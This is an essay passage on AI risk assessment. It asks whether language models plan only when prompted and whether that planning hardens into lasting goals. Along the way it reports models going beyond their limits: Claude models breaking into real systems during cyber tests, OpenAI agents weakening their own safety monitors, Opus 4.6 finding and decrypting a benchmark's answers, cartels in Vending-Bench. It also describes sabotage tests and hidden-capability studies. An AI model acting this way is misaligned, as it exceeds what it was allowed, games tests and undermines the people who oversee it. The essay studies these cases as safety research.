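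A model tends to give the kind of answer its training rewarded, even when a program would be the best answer. One reader of Veedrac's essay wondered whether OpenAI would have its evaluators discourage models from writing code that calls the model again, which would make the models safer but less capable. Developers have mostly done the opposite, and now train models to use tools and direct other agents.

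Many agents now routinely run the code they write, so the premise that somebody runs the program is no longer the weak point it seemed to be in 2022. In the same discussion, a commenter predicted that someone would run such code, and that someone could build a tool to do it at the press of a button. Veedrac agreed that people were already running code from GPT-3 but didn't want readers to conclude only that people shouldn't run it. Code is a quick and precise way for text to affect the world, but there are many others.

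The idea that the program would keep improving has much less support. Errors compound over long chains of steps, as Veedrac admits in the story, and most of the branches would probably fail. Veedrac answers that only one branch needs to survive. But that branch would have to tell which of its changes were improvements, and many tasks have no quick test for that. The ending also requires one branch to shut down the others, which Veedrac told a reader is possible because they all run on the same computer with the same permissions. An operator can prevent this by running each agent in its own restricted environment, as long as the restrictions hold.

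One of the story's reassurances is less convincing now than when it was written. A commenter pointed out that a model can plan across many forward passes by writing to its own prompt, and can copy important details forward before they leave the context window. Veedrac replied that a model would also have to decide to do this, that almost none of its training text encouraged it, and that training would penalise the habit. That was reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but reinforcement learning on long tasks now rewards a model for writing notes that help it finish.

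So today's agents know such programs, can run them, and get better answers by doing so on some tasks, as the story's premises require. They haven't been shown to improve themselves in the way its ending requires.

### Is an agent only a tool?

One reader summarised the main point of Veedrac's essay as agency being independent of optimising power, and Veedrac agreed that this was a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter said such claims were clearly false under any reasonable definitions of the two terms, and that the essay was more like a story than an argument.

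Veedrac defended the narrower claim that working out the steps of a good plan is a different skill from carrying it out, or wanting to, and that agency is mostly the latter. The critic objected that an agent has to think while it carries out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine one system that plans every step in advance and another that merely acts. The critic made the same objection to Yudkowsky's remark that one line of code separates a system that writes plans from one that acts on them, saying that this may be true in the limit but confuses people about realistic systems.

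Veedrac answered that the model in the story doesn't plan everything in advance either. It produces each action when the program prompts it, and thinking of a good next action is still different from being the agent that takes it. The critic then admitted that they hadn't read the essay very carefully and might have misunderstood it, but kept the objection.

Veedrac's distinction holds for a single step. A model told that the venue has cancelled and the only free hall seats 120 can name a good next move, whether or not a scaffold will carry it out. The critic's argument is stronger for a long job, where each step depends on what the agent noticed earlier and how it recovered from mistakes. Models seem to learn much of this by practising, as Gemma3-12B did on its website tasks. A model that had never practised acting, like the one in the story, would be more likely to produce failed scripts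 than a self-improving swarm. But this is little reassurance now, because developers give their leading models that practice.

Another objection was that most highly optimised results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision, for example, just produces a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac replied that this is safe because the domain is so narrow. A model that may use anything in the world to get the measurement has dangerous options as well as safe ones. Yudkowsky's concern about breadth is the same, and it is why a wider search for means is the most worrying thing a model could start doing by itself.

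### The test that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised

Anthropic has described a case of a model widening its search. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, with several agents working together. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model began with ordinary web searches. On one question it searched in twelve languages and used about 30 million tokens.

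After hundreds of failed searches, the question looked so specific as to be contrived, and the model considered whether it came from a test of AI systems or might have no answer. The model worked through candidate benchmarks, gave sub-agents part of the search, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers. This happened on two of the 1,266 problems. The model submitted one answer directly and the other after confirming it with an ordinary search.

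Opus 4.6 tried the same approach on 16 more problems, but technical obstacles stopped it. In four cases it gave up looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable answer. Altogether, it tried this approach on about 1.4% of the problems. Anthropic believes this is the first documented case of a model identifying and solving a test without knowing beforehand which test it was. Earlier models could often tell a test from a real task, but Opus 4.6 also acted on what it had worked out.

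Anthropic doesn't regard this as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search, but it does see reason to worry about how far a model might go to finish a long and difficult task. The case also combines all the ways a model could elicit its own planning. Opus 4.6 reasoned at length, wrote instructions for other agents, and turned to a method nobody had suggested.

Unintended solutions of all kinds were more frequent with several agents (0.87%) than with one (0.24%). These rates seem to cover more than the cases where the model recognised the test and went after the answers, which is how The Decoder describes them. Anthropic's corrections to the model's system card list 11 unintended solutions with several agents and 3 with one, which match the two percentages. Many of the 11 probably came from answers that had leaked onto the web. When Anthropic removed the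 leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them.

The difference between the setups may partly be luck. If they were equally likely to produce unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. Several agents may also run more searches in total, giving them more chances to come across an answer.

### A change of mode, or only persistence?

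When a model widens its search after failing, the failure may have changed how it chooses its actions, so that it now predicts what different approaches would achieve and picks one. Or the model may have kept trying things in the same way as before and reached an unusual idea after trying the more usual ones.

Either a change of mode or persistence alone could explain the late timing in BrowseComp. Suppose each search has a one in 1,000 chance of leading the model to wonder whether the question comes from a test. The chance that this has happened is 1% after 10 searches and 39% after 500, even though the model hasn't changed. With a change of mode, the idea would become more likely per search as failures mounted. Anthropic could check this by counting, in its transcripts, how often the model raised the idea after 50, 100 or 500 failed searches. The same count would show whether several agents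 are more prone to unusual approaches or only search more.

Looking for the source of a strange question is also a normal research method, and a librarian given a difficult quiz question might look for the quiz. When Opus 4.6 confirmed one of its answers through an ordinary search, it was still doing the job it had been given. The four cases in which it stopped looking for the answer are better evidence of a change, because a model that was only being persistent should have kept trying to answer the original question. Even then, the model may have lost track of its task because the task was long, as agents often do.

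Cursor's example is harder to attribute to persistence, because the agent changed its method after only one failed step. It came to believe that someone had already fixed the bug, so it looked for that fix instead. Any planner needs to be able to make this kind of revision, which resembles the event agent looking for another hall after a cancellation. It needn't involve much lookahead, though, since programmers commonly search for existing fixes out of habit.

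OpenAI's cases are just as ambiguous. In October 2026 the company disclosed that its agents had interpreted routine instructions so broadly that they weakened its safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Mowshowitz's explanation of the earlier case, that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, suggests persistence rather than planning. But a persistent model still has to find a way round each obstacle, and that may take real planning.

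Persistence is probably the simpler explanation for most of BrowseComp, and a change of approach is probably the better explanation for Cursor's agent. An operator would need different precautions against each. A limit on the number of attempts would stop a model that reaches unusual ideas only after hundreds of failures, but it would do little about an agent that changes its approach at the first obstacle. That agent would need clear limits on its methods before it starts.

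## Does planning on demand lead to a lasting goal of the model's own?

An organiser who tells an agent to fill a hall for an event in six weeks gives it a temporary goal. After the event, attendance should matter no more to the agent than it did before the request. Some AI safety researchers doubt that very capable planners will work this way. They expect such a planner to end up with a lasting goal, which it would pursue whoever was asking and whatever the task. An operator could still get the planner to make plans, but would no longer choose their goal.

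### One goal everywhere, or a goal from the context

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue posted online, sets out the disagreement clearly. One participant, Matt, accepts that a capable system must be able to work toward goals, but thinks the context can supply them. Such a system might have one goal today, another tomorrow, and none when nobody asks for anything. Matt's opponent thinks high capability leads to a single goal that the system works toward in every context. Matt regards a fixed goal like this as far more obviously dangerous than goals that depend on context.

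The two kinds of system are easy to confuse, because they can look the same on any one task. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about how AI might seize control, separates two claims that differ mainly in word order:

- For every task, there is an outcome that the model works toward.
- There is an outcome that the model works toward in every task.

An agent that fills a hall for an event on Monday and trims a budget on Tuesday pursues a separate outcome in each task. It has a lasting goal only if some further outcome, such as gaining control of more accounts, explains its choices on both days. Evidence that models plan well mostly shows that they have a goal for each task, and the essay argues that this doesn't establish a single goal across tasks.

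### A research project that needs more computing power

Matt's main example is an AI that completes a six-month machine-learning research project. It has to identify an objective, break it into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. Matt asks whether it must also want to finish the project by any means. It might be able to hack into a server to get more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but see no reason to. It would plan carefully which experiment to run without ever considering the hack.

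The opponent first takes this to mean a planner with a rule against stealing. The opponent says such a system could exist and be stable, but that training in the right rules would be about as hard as training in the right goal. Matt means something looser. An AI that learns from human examples might pick up researchers' tactics and become good at combining them. If taking other people's GPUs isn't among those tactics, the AI may not think of it.

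The opponent objects that an AI that does research well must have learned to plan around new obstacles, because researchers keep meeting obstacles that nobody has met before, and stored plans are least useful there. Much of that skill consists of noticing missing knowledge, finding it and using it to plan. An AI capable of research will have practised this in thousands of different situations, so the habit should have become general.

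Nothing obvious would then confine the habit to approved methods. When the project runs short of computing power, the AI looks for more and finds GPUs on a server. It searches for login details, asks people for access or tries to trick them into giving it, and looks elsewhere if those attempts fail. The opponent claims that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than getting these GPUs does.

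Matt replies that greater capability may come from better stored habits, with no more search than before. A chess program with well-trained judgement of positions beats one with crude rules, even if both search ahead in the same way. Similarly, an AI could get better at research because its habits and judgements combine more effectively. Matt also argues that knowing about a means differs from including it in a search. A model might know how to break into a server, yet consider only research methods when it plans. A single system could also choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

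What a model knows also depends on how the question arises. Some models can say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The opponent grants this about individual facts. But general ways of looking for knowledge, such as listing a hundred related things or asking where the answer might be, work whatever the fact is.

Matt admits to having no refutation of the claim about the ten parts, and both agree that "different" needs a better definition. The dialogue dates from around the time of o1, and later events partly support the opponent. Models have since tried unauthorised means in real work, as when Claude Opus 5 tried to get around network restrictions to finish a user's task. But an AI that steals GPUs for one user's project and has no interest in them on the next has no lasting goal, even though it is dangerous. It would take a further argument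 to show that searching widely for means leads to a fixed goal.

### Would reflection fix a goal in place?

That further argument is that goals which vary with context are unstable once a system reflects on them. The dialogue's opponent asserts this at the start, but the participants stop before discussing it properly. They come closest in some thought experiments about training.

Suppose developers train a capable planner to write only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". Matt is more than 80% confident that it would learn a separate, simple rule for those prompts rather than search for ways to bring about "blah". The opponent came to agree, but they still disagreed about a harder case, in which developers train the AI to favour one scientist's research style. Matt expects this training to change which ideas the AI considers without changing its goal. The opponent expects that after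 six months on a hard problem, the AI would notice that it rarely had certain kinds of idea and would correct for it. By the opponent's logic, the AI would tend to lose any habit that gets in the way of its goal, including a habit of leaving other people's GPUs alone.

A commenter on the dialogue hoped an AI could reflect enough to be useful but not enough to overturn its instructions. Developers might let it rethink its methods but block it from rethinking anything at a higher level. The opponent thought such a block was possible but would require a deep understanding of the AI's internals. The block would actively hinder the solution, and it would have to hold while the AI worked for six months on a seemingly impossible problem.

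Seth Herd discusses reflection in much more detail in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He imagines SuperClaude, a well-behaved future agent with some long-term memory and roughly the ability of a focused person. After sorting product reviews, SuperClaude asks itself why it was doing that. It wanted to evaluate the product because the user had asked it to. Usually it stops there and hands over the results. But the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users ask, and its training has left no clear answer.

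Changing a goal is normally a bad way to achieve it, since an agent asked to fetch coffee won't do so if it decides to do something else. Herd argues that understanding a vague goal better does help the agent achieve it, and developers train agents to clarify such goals. The agent might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended. It might also conclude that following instructions means acting on earlier text in its context, and that it can write that text itself.

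Ordinary training may not prevent a model from developing a lasting goal of its own. Reinforcement learning penalises a model that abandons its task halfway, but the pressure fades once the model stops doing so in training. By then, the model has learned to persist with whatever goal it has.

Herd adds that reflection might make a goal permanent. A system with several goals can't pursue them all at full effort. Once it realises this, it has a reason to decide which matters most and to stop its future self from changing the order. An instruction to pursue something to the best of its ability could trigger this, because the system might reason that it can do its best only by keeping the goal for good. This is the most direct route yet proposed from a goal-priority prompt to a lasting goal, but it needs memory, or the conclusion would disappear with the conversation.

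The strongest objection in the comments on Herd's essay is that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can think about why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. The commenter argues that developers have trained language models to follow instructions at enormous expense, so the tendency is probably too deeply ingrained for a model to reason its way out of.

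This is a good reply to the idea that a model could think itself into an entirely new goal. It is weaker against reinterpretation, since the commenter accepts that models might learn the wrong version of instruction-following or find creative ways to misread instructions. Also, the body keeps producing thirst whatever a person thinks, whereas a model's obedience is learned, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) show that it can fail in unusual contexts.

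As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments on what happens when models reason about their goals at length. There were anecdotes, such as reports that after long conversations with users, versions of GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Herd also walked Claude Opus 4.1 through the argument. The model came up with many of the arguments on its own, but it needed substantial prodding to follow them very far. So the argument's outcome is possible in a stronger model with memory, but there is little basis for saying how likely it is.

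### What the takeover stories assume

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines two well-known stories about how training could go wrong. In one, a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In the other, a model comes to value reward itself and takes control to secure more of it. Both stories require a model that has preferences about the world that stay the same across tasks and extend beyond the current task, and that plans mainly to satisfy those preferences. The essay calls this combination "Consequentialist Planning", which requires much more than choosing actions by their predicted outcomes.

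The essay accepts that future models will plan capably and get around obstacles. For example, a model might make sure a user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and then investigate a scientific question for somebody else. What stays the same across these tasks could be a standard for choosing plans, such as doing what the user asks without causing harm. This standard needn't favour any particular future. A lasting goal would also compete with the model's current task, so there is some reason to expect training to remove it.

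A common argument is that any goal gives a model a reason to protect that goal. If someone replaces the event agent's goal, for example, the hall is less likely to be full. The essay's answer is that having some reason to do something is different from having enough reason. A person who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but other values usually outweigh it. The event agent might likewise care more about the organiser's right to call off the event than about filling the hall. A goal-priority prompt weakens such competing values, so this answer is less reassuring when an operator has used one.

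A commenter asked whether harmlessness is itself a lasting goal, since it concerns outcomes and applies in every context. The essay's author answered that harmlessness works as a filter on plans. The commenter objected that a filter which rejects plans because of future harm still prefers some futures to others. The line between a filter and a goal is blurry, but it matters in practice. Unlike an agent with a filter, an agent that wants to minimise harm in the world always has something to do, even when nobody has given it a task.

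Another comment describes how a goal could last without being part of the model. Suppose a model takes its goals entirely from context, and a page of text with a typo tells it to make paperclips. The model hacks some computers and gives the same page to each copy it makes of itself. This resembles Veedrac's paperclip program, and an ordinary agent could do something similar on a small scale by writing a goal into a file that it rereads every morning. An operator can find and delete such a file much more easily than they can remove a goal from a model's parameters.

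### Models as simulators of characters

Some researchers think of a language model as a simulator that predicts what various characters would write. On this view, goals belong to the characters. The helpful assistant is the character that developers have trained the model to play most reliably. This view is close to Christiano's imitation route. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* suggests that a capable future assistant might work this way, choosing from the kinds of plans people make. As *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* points out, the right prompt can also make a model act as a more goal-directed character.

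If this view is right, elicited planning should end when the model stops playing the character. A model could be a ruthless trader in one conversation and a patient tutor in the next, and carry nothing over. Within a conversation, though, a long record of a character's behavior should make the model continue that behavior, even against its instructions and even if a different model wrote the record. The model might also slide into another character without being asked. In a passage that Herd quotes, Anthropic reports that in tests where Claude Opus 4 had specific tasks or roles, it drifted into a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

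A model with a lasting goal should push toward the same outcome whichever character it is playing, and resist a record that leads away from it.

Elicited planning can be dangerous even if the simulator view is right, because a character can plan well and do real damage while the conversation lasts. Lengthy reinforcement learning might also train a model to play one character in almost every context. If that character had a goal of its own, the distinction between the model's goal and the character's would matter much less.

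### Goal drift

Researchers have tested how firmly models hold on to a goal during long tasks, and whether they can let go of one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told a model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and each stock suited only one of these goals. Goal drift means moving away from the goal in the prompt. They scored it as

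goal drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them in the test.

A model that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone, and 60% in the test, scores 0.2.

In one test, news articles and emails from investors urged the model toward the opposite goal. With a plain prompt, models told to maximise profits ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. A goal-priority prompt therefore makes a goal last longer within a conversation, as the operator who writes it intends.

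Another test bears more directly on lasting goals. The model had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back and sell the polluting stocks. If it couldn't switch back, profit would have become a goal in itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, although in the hardest version it often failed to sell the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, and drift generally grew as that phase got longer.

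Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they cleared the conversation but kept the portfolio and system prompt, longer profit-seeking phases no longer produced more drift. Padding the conversation with a repeated token produced much less drift than the original history, so length alone wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, models became more likely to go wrong as the number of strings grew. The researchers conclude that models were mostly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though they call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive.

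This supports Matt's side and the simulator view, because the apparent new goal was in the conversation and did not persist outside it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when developers train a model on thousands of long tasks, since these tests didn't change the model's parameters.

Newer models hold their goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 30 steps of the same pressure, with a strongly worded prompt. But when given a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. The simulator view predicts that a model will continue another's mistakes in this way. However, the effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the models ordered a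 queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after a similar handover.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a goal could persist after the instruction that created it was removed. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning mostly did too. The researchers can't tell whether the models that continued had missed the edit or disregarded it. Either way, an operator who wants to change an agent's goal would be wise to start a new conversation.

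The Claude result also counts slightly against Herd's worry, since reasoning made the model follow its current instruction more closely. But the model was reasoning about investments, not about why it follows instructions at all.

Less drift has drawbacks too. Menon and colleagues note that an agent which holds firmly to its goal may be harder to correct. Models currently have trouble keeping to a goal, which limits how long they could carry on a deception.

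The best evidence in this work for something that lasts across contexts comes from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule in the system prompt and then 12 coding requests. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule told GPT-5 mini to export user records without anonymising them, it always complied if there were no such comments and almost never did if there were. When the rule required anonymising and the comments argued against it, the agent almost always followed the rule. On another task, where the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request.

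Training therefore seems to have given GPT-5 mini a lean toward privacy and security that can override an operator's instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar lean in two of the three pairs of values tested, while Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way on privacy. But such a lean could be only a standard for choosing plans, as in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*. The experiment measured whether agents kept to the rule, not whether they would look for other ways to protect privacy, as an agent with privacy as its lasting goal would. Some of the comments also looked like urgent orders from a legal department, which a sensible programmer might well obey.

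### Do long chains of reasoning fail in consistent ways?

If longer reasoning brought out a lasting goal, a model's failures should become more consistent as it reasons for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the reverse. They had models attempt the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

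Suppose an agent should order 200 chairs. If it orders 220 every time, all its error is bias and it scores 0. If it orders 180, 200 and 220 on three attempts, its average is right, so all its error is variance and it scores 1. If it orders 200, 220 and 240, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is about 267, so it scores 267/667, or 0.4. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of the measure.

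They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On questions where models reasoned longer, variance made up more of the error. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about equally accurate. It remains unclear whether longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because confusion may instead make an attempt run longer.

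Larger models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, their consistency stayed the same or fell slightly, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

A more relevant result for an operator who asks for more planning is that raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. By contrast, models were less consistent when they happened to reason for longer than usual. Averaging several attempts also made answers more consistent, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

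The study drew quick criticism. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. The measure gives orders of 199, 200 and 201 chairs the same score as orders of 100, 200 and 300, so a superhuman planner that rarely erred could count as very incoherent. RobertM also argues that we can learn nothing about a capable model with a bad goal from a small model that fails consistently because it lacks ability. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the measure combines problems that have different causes and remedies. Replying to RobertM, the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of its claims about alignment went too far.

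The result is weak evidence against models having lasting goals. These models' mistakes on long problems don't look like the product of hidden planning toward a consistent goal. But a model with a lasting goal would have no reason to pursue it by getting a chemistry question wrong, and it wouldn't have to use the same means every time. The event agent, for example, could fill the hall through newsletters in one run and posters in another while keeping the same goal.

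Consistent misconduct can also persist through very long tasks, as Claude Opus 5's repeated cartels in Vending-Bench Arena showed. Hägele and colleagues allow for this, since they expect bias to dominate when people give a model a badly chosen goal, and the arena prompt's only goal was the bank balance. But the operator supplied that goal. To find a goal of the model's own, researchers would have to give it many unrelated tasks and check whether its failures tend in the same direction, such as toward more money or wider access. Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same task, so their measure couldn't detect such a tendency.

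## What planning on demand means for risk assessment

An assessor who watches a model answer questions, fix code and stop when the task is done may see little planning toward distant outcomes. Under other conditions, the model might still do things that only make sense as steps toward such outcomes, like hiding its actions from the people in charge. A model that is safe because it doesn't usually plan that far ahead stops being safe if something makes it do so.

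Christiano raised this worry in the forum discussion where he listed his five routes. He imagined an attacker finding an input that repurposes a model's existing machinery for planning or prediction. He wrote that it could be a bad situation if models are "safe" only because "they aren't behaving as consequentialists". A compromised model might design similar inputs for other models, so even a chance failure could spread like a virus. Christiano considered this much more speculative and less important than the five routes. But the worry no longer depends on an attacker, because ordinary operators get models to plan every day, mostly for good reasons.

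### Testing the argument

The best-supported step in the argument is that models can plan. Frontier models can write valid plans of several hundred steps and do a little planning without writing anything down.

The claim that models don't use this ability by default has less support, because the best measurements come from chat models of early 2025. If a current model uses more of its planning ability without prompting, its default behaviour would be a better guide to what it can do. This wouldn't make the model safer, but assessors would see more of its planning.

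Planning is a risk only if it leads to harm, and often it doesn't. A goal-priority prompt can make a model give less weight to everything except the goal, but raising the effort setting doesn't do this directly. So an assessor who only raises the effort setting could see better plans but miss the change in conduct that makes planning dangerous.

### Are the prompts too unusual to matter?

A sceptic could reply that elicited misconduct is an artefact of the forceful instructions and contrived situations that testers use. Hopman and colleagues' results partly support this, since their agents rarely misbehaved when given passages from the prompts of real products.

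Several incidents in 2026 make the reply less convincing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

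Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the year's incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

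These were hacking exercises with safeguards turned off, and four of them involved false information. An agent that tidies a mailing list faces nothing similar. The unusual conditions probably explain much of the misconduct, which is a reason to expect less of it in ordinary use. That reason is much weaker when an attacker can choose the conditions, since an attacker can easily tell a model that it is in a simulation.

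The rate of incidents also depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as severe, so the rate was four in total, or about one in 120 million. The UK institute's figure is about one in five. These rates aren't directly comparable because they cover different models and degrees of misconduct. Also, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts, so those transcripts are a poor guide to what it would do if it had one.

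### Three questions for an assessor

An assessor should ask separately whether a model can do something harmful, whether it does so by default, and whether it does so when pushed. The last question also requires estimating who would push it and how often.

As an invented example, suppose a model runs a million times. It misbehaves in 0.01% of runs with ordinary prompts. One run in a thousand has a prompt that pushes it, and it misbehaves in 60% of those runs.

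| Kind of prompt | Runs | Rate of misconduct | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| Pushes the model | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

The pushed runs are a tiny share of the total but account for six out of every seven cases. An assessor who tested only ordinary prompts would measure the 0.01% correctly, then predict 100 cases instead of 700. In general,

expected cases = N × [(1 − q) × d + q × e],

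where N is the number of runs, q is the share in which something pushes the model, d is the default rate of misconduct and e is the rate when pushed. With the rates above, pushed runs cause as many cases as all the others combined once q reaches about one in 6,000.

An assessor can estimate d by sampling ordinary use and e by running tests. The share q is harder to estimate because it depends on who is pushing the model. Some operators write "whatever it takes" without meaning harm, and a developer could estimate how many by searching its logs. Attackers are rarer, but they repeat whatever works, so a successful attack could go from no runs to thousands overnight. An agent might also read an instruction like "whatever it takes" on a web page, or write one itself when it delegates a task to a copy of itself.

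The formula counts cases without weighting them by severity. A lie to a drinks supplier and an attack on a hospital's computers would each count once. For catastrophic harms, even an expected count far below one may be too high.

### Drawing out what a model can do

To find out what a model can do, evaluators try to elicit its best performance. They rewrite the prompt, raise the effort setting, allow repeated attempts and build better scaffolds. Some also remove the model's refusals or fine-tune it on examples of the task.

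Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that elicitation can work better on some tests than on others. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic had tried several prompts but hadn't fine-tuned the model for the test, and it acknowledges that the model might have done better under other conditions. In another test, the model had to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic judged that it had elicited too little of the model's ability on this test to trust the results.

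On a software optimization task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than twice what it managed with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available tools were partly limiting what the model could do.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built "password-locked" models to study elicitation in cases where researchers already know what the model can do. They trained strong models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password, sometimes even on tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. Later studies hid abilities in ways that were harder to undo. Across these studies, prompting alone often failed to recover hidden abilities, while fine-tuning was more reliable but not certain to work.

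These experiments used artificial locks, and an ability that has merely gone unused might be easier to elicit. They still show why a failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evaluators may have used the wrong prompt, given up too early or tested a model that was deliberately underperforming. A single success does show that the model has the ability, at least under some conditions.

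A model can pass a long series of tests and still misbehave on rare occasions. If it misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 10,000 cases in a million runs. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 runs without misbehavior. These limits apply only to runs like the ones tested, so good results on polite prompts provide almost no evidence about how the model responds to forceful ones.

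Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its important alignment tests both normally and with steering vectors meant to suppress the model's belief that it was being tested. This is also a form of elicitation, but it aims to show how the model would behave in real use rather than how well it can perform.

Evaluators can check their methods by planting a behaviour in a model and trying to find it. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 system prompts that made it behave in odd ways, and an automated auditor identified the behaviour in 7 out of 10 cases. In one of the three misses, the model was quietly underperforming at research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. For planning, an assessor could prompt a model to work toward a distant outcome and see whether the usual tests detect it.

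### What real assessments rely on

Published risk assessments generally rely on models having no dangerous lasting goals and on limits to what models can do, rather than on the assumption that models never plan.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 concerns sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible". Most of its case is about what it calls coherent misaligned goals, which are lasting goals that a model would pursue flexibly across many situations and try to hide from people.

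Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goal of this kind. The model's training gave it little incentive to develop one, tests found no sign of one, and the model probably couldn't have hidden one from those tests. Further evidence comes from models that Anthropic deliberately tried to make misaligned. One misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and others readily admitted to lying when pressed. A model with a hidden objective needed intensive extra training before it stopped confessing.

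None of these reasons depends on Opus 4.6 being a poor or reluctant planner. Anthropic separately argues that Opus 4.6 lacks the ability to get far with an ambitious harmful scheme before somebody notices, because it can't do enough reasoning without writing it down or carry out long enough plans. If that is right, the possibility of dormant planning doesn't weaken the argument, because no prompt can elicit an ability that a model doesn't have. But the argument depends on the tests having found the model's real limits, and the 427-fold speedup is a reason for some doubt.

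Anthropic's argument is weaker against what it calls context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and shows no sign of it elsewhere. A prompt that elicits harmful planning for one conversation could cause this kind of misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument in this case depends more on which scenarios it tested, and that it knows of no way to rule out others.

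Anthropic's assessment also relies heavily on the model's inclinations. It covers eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rates the model's lack of propensity as a strong protection on three of them and a moderate one on the other five. It rates monitoring and similar safeguards as only a moderate protection on five routes and a weak one on three. But a forceful prompt can change the model's propensity.

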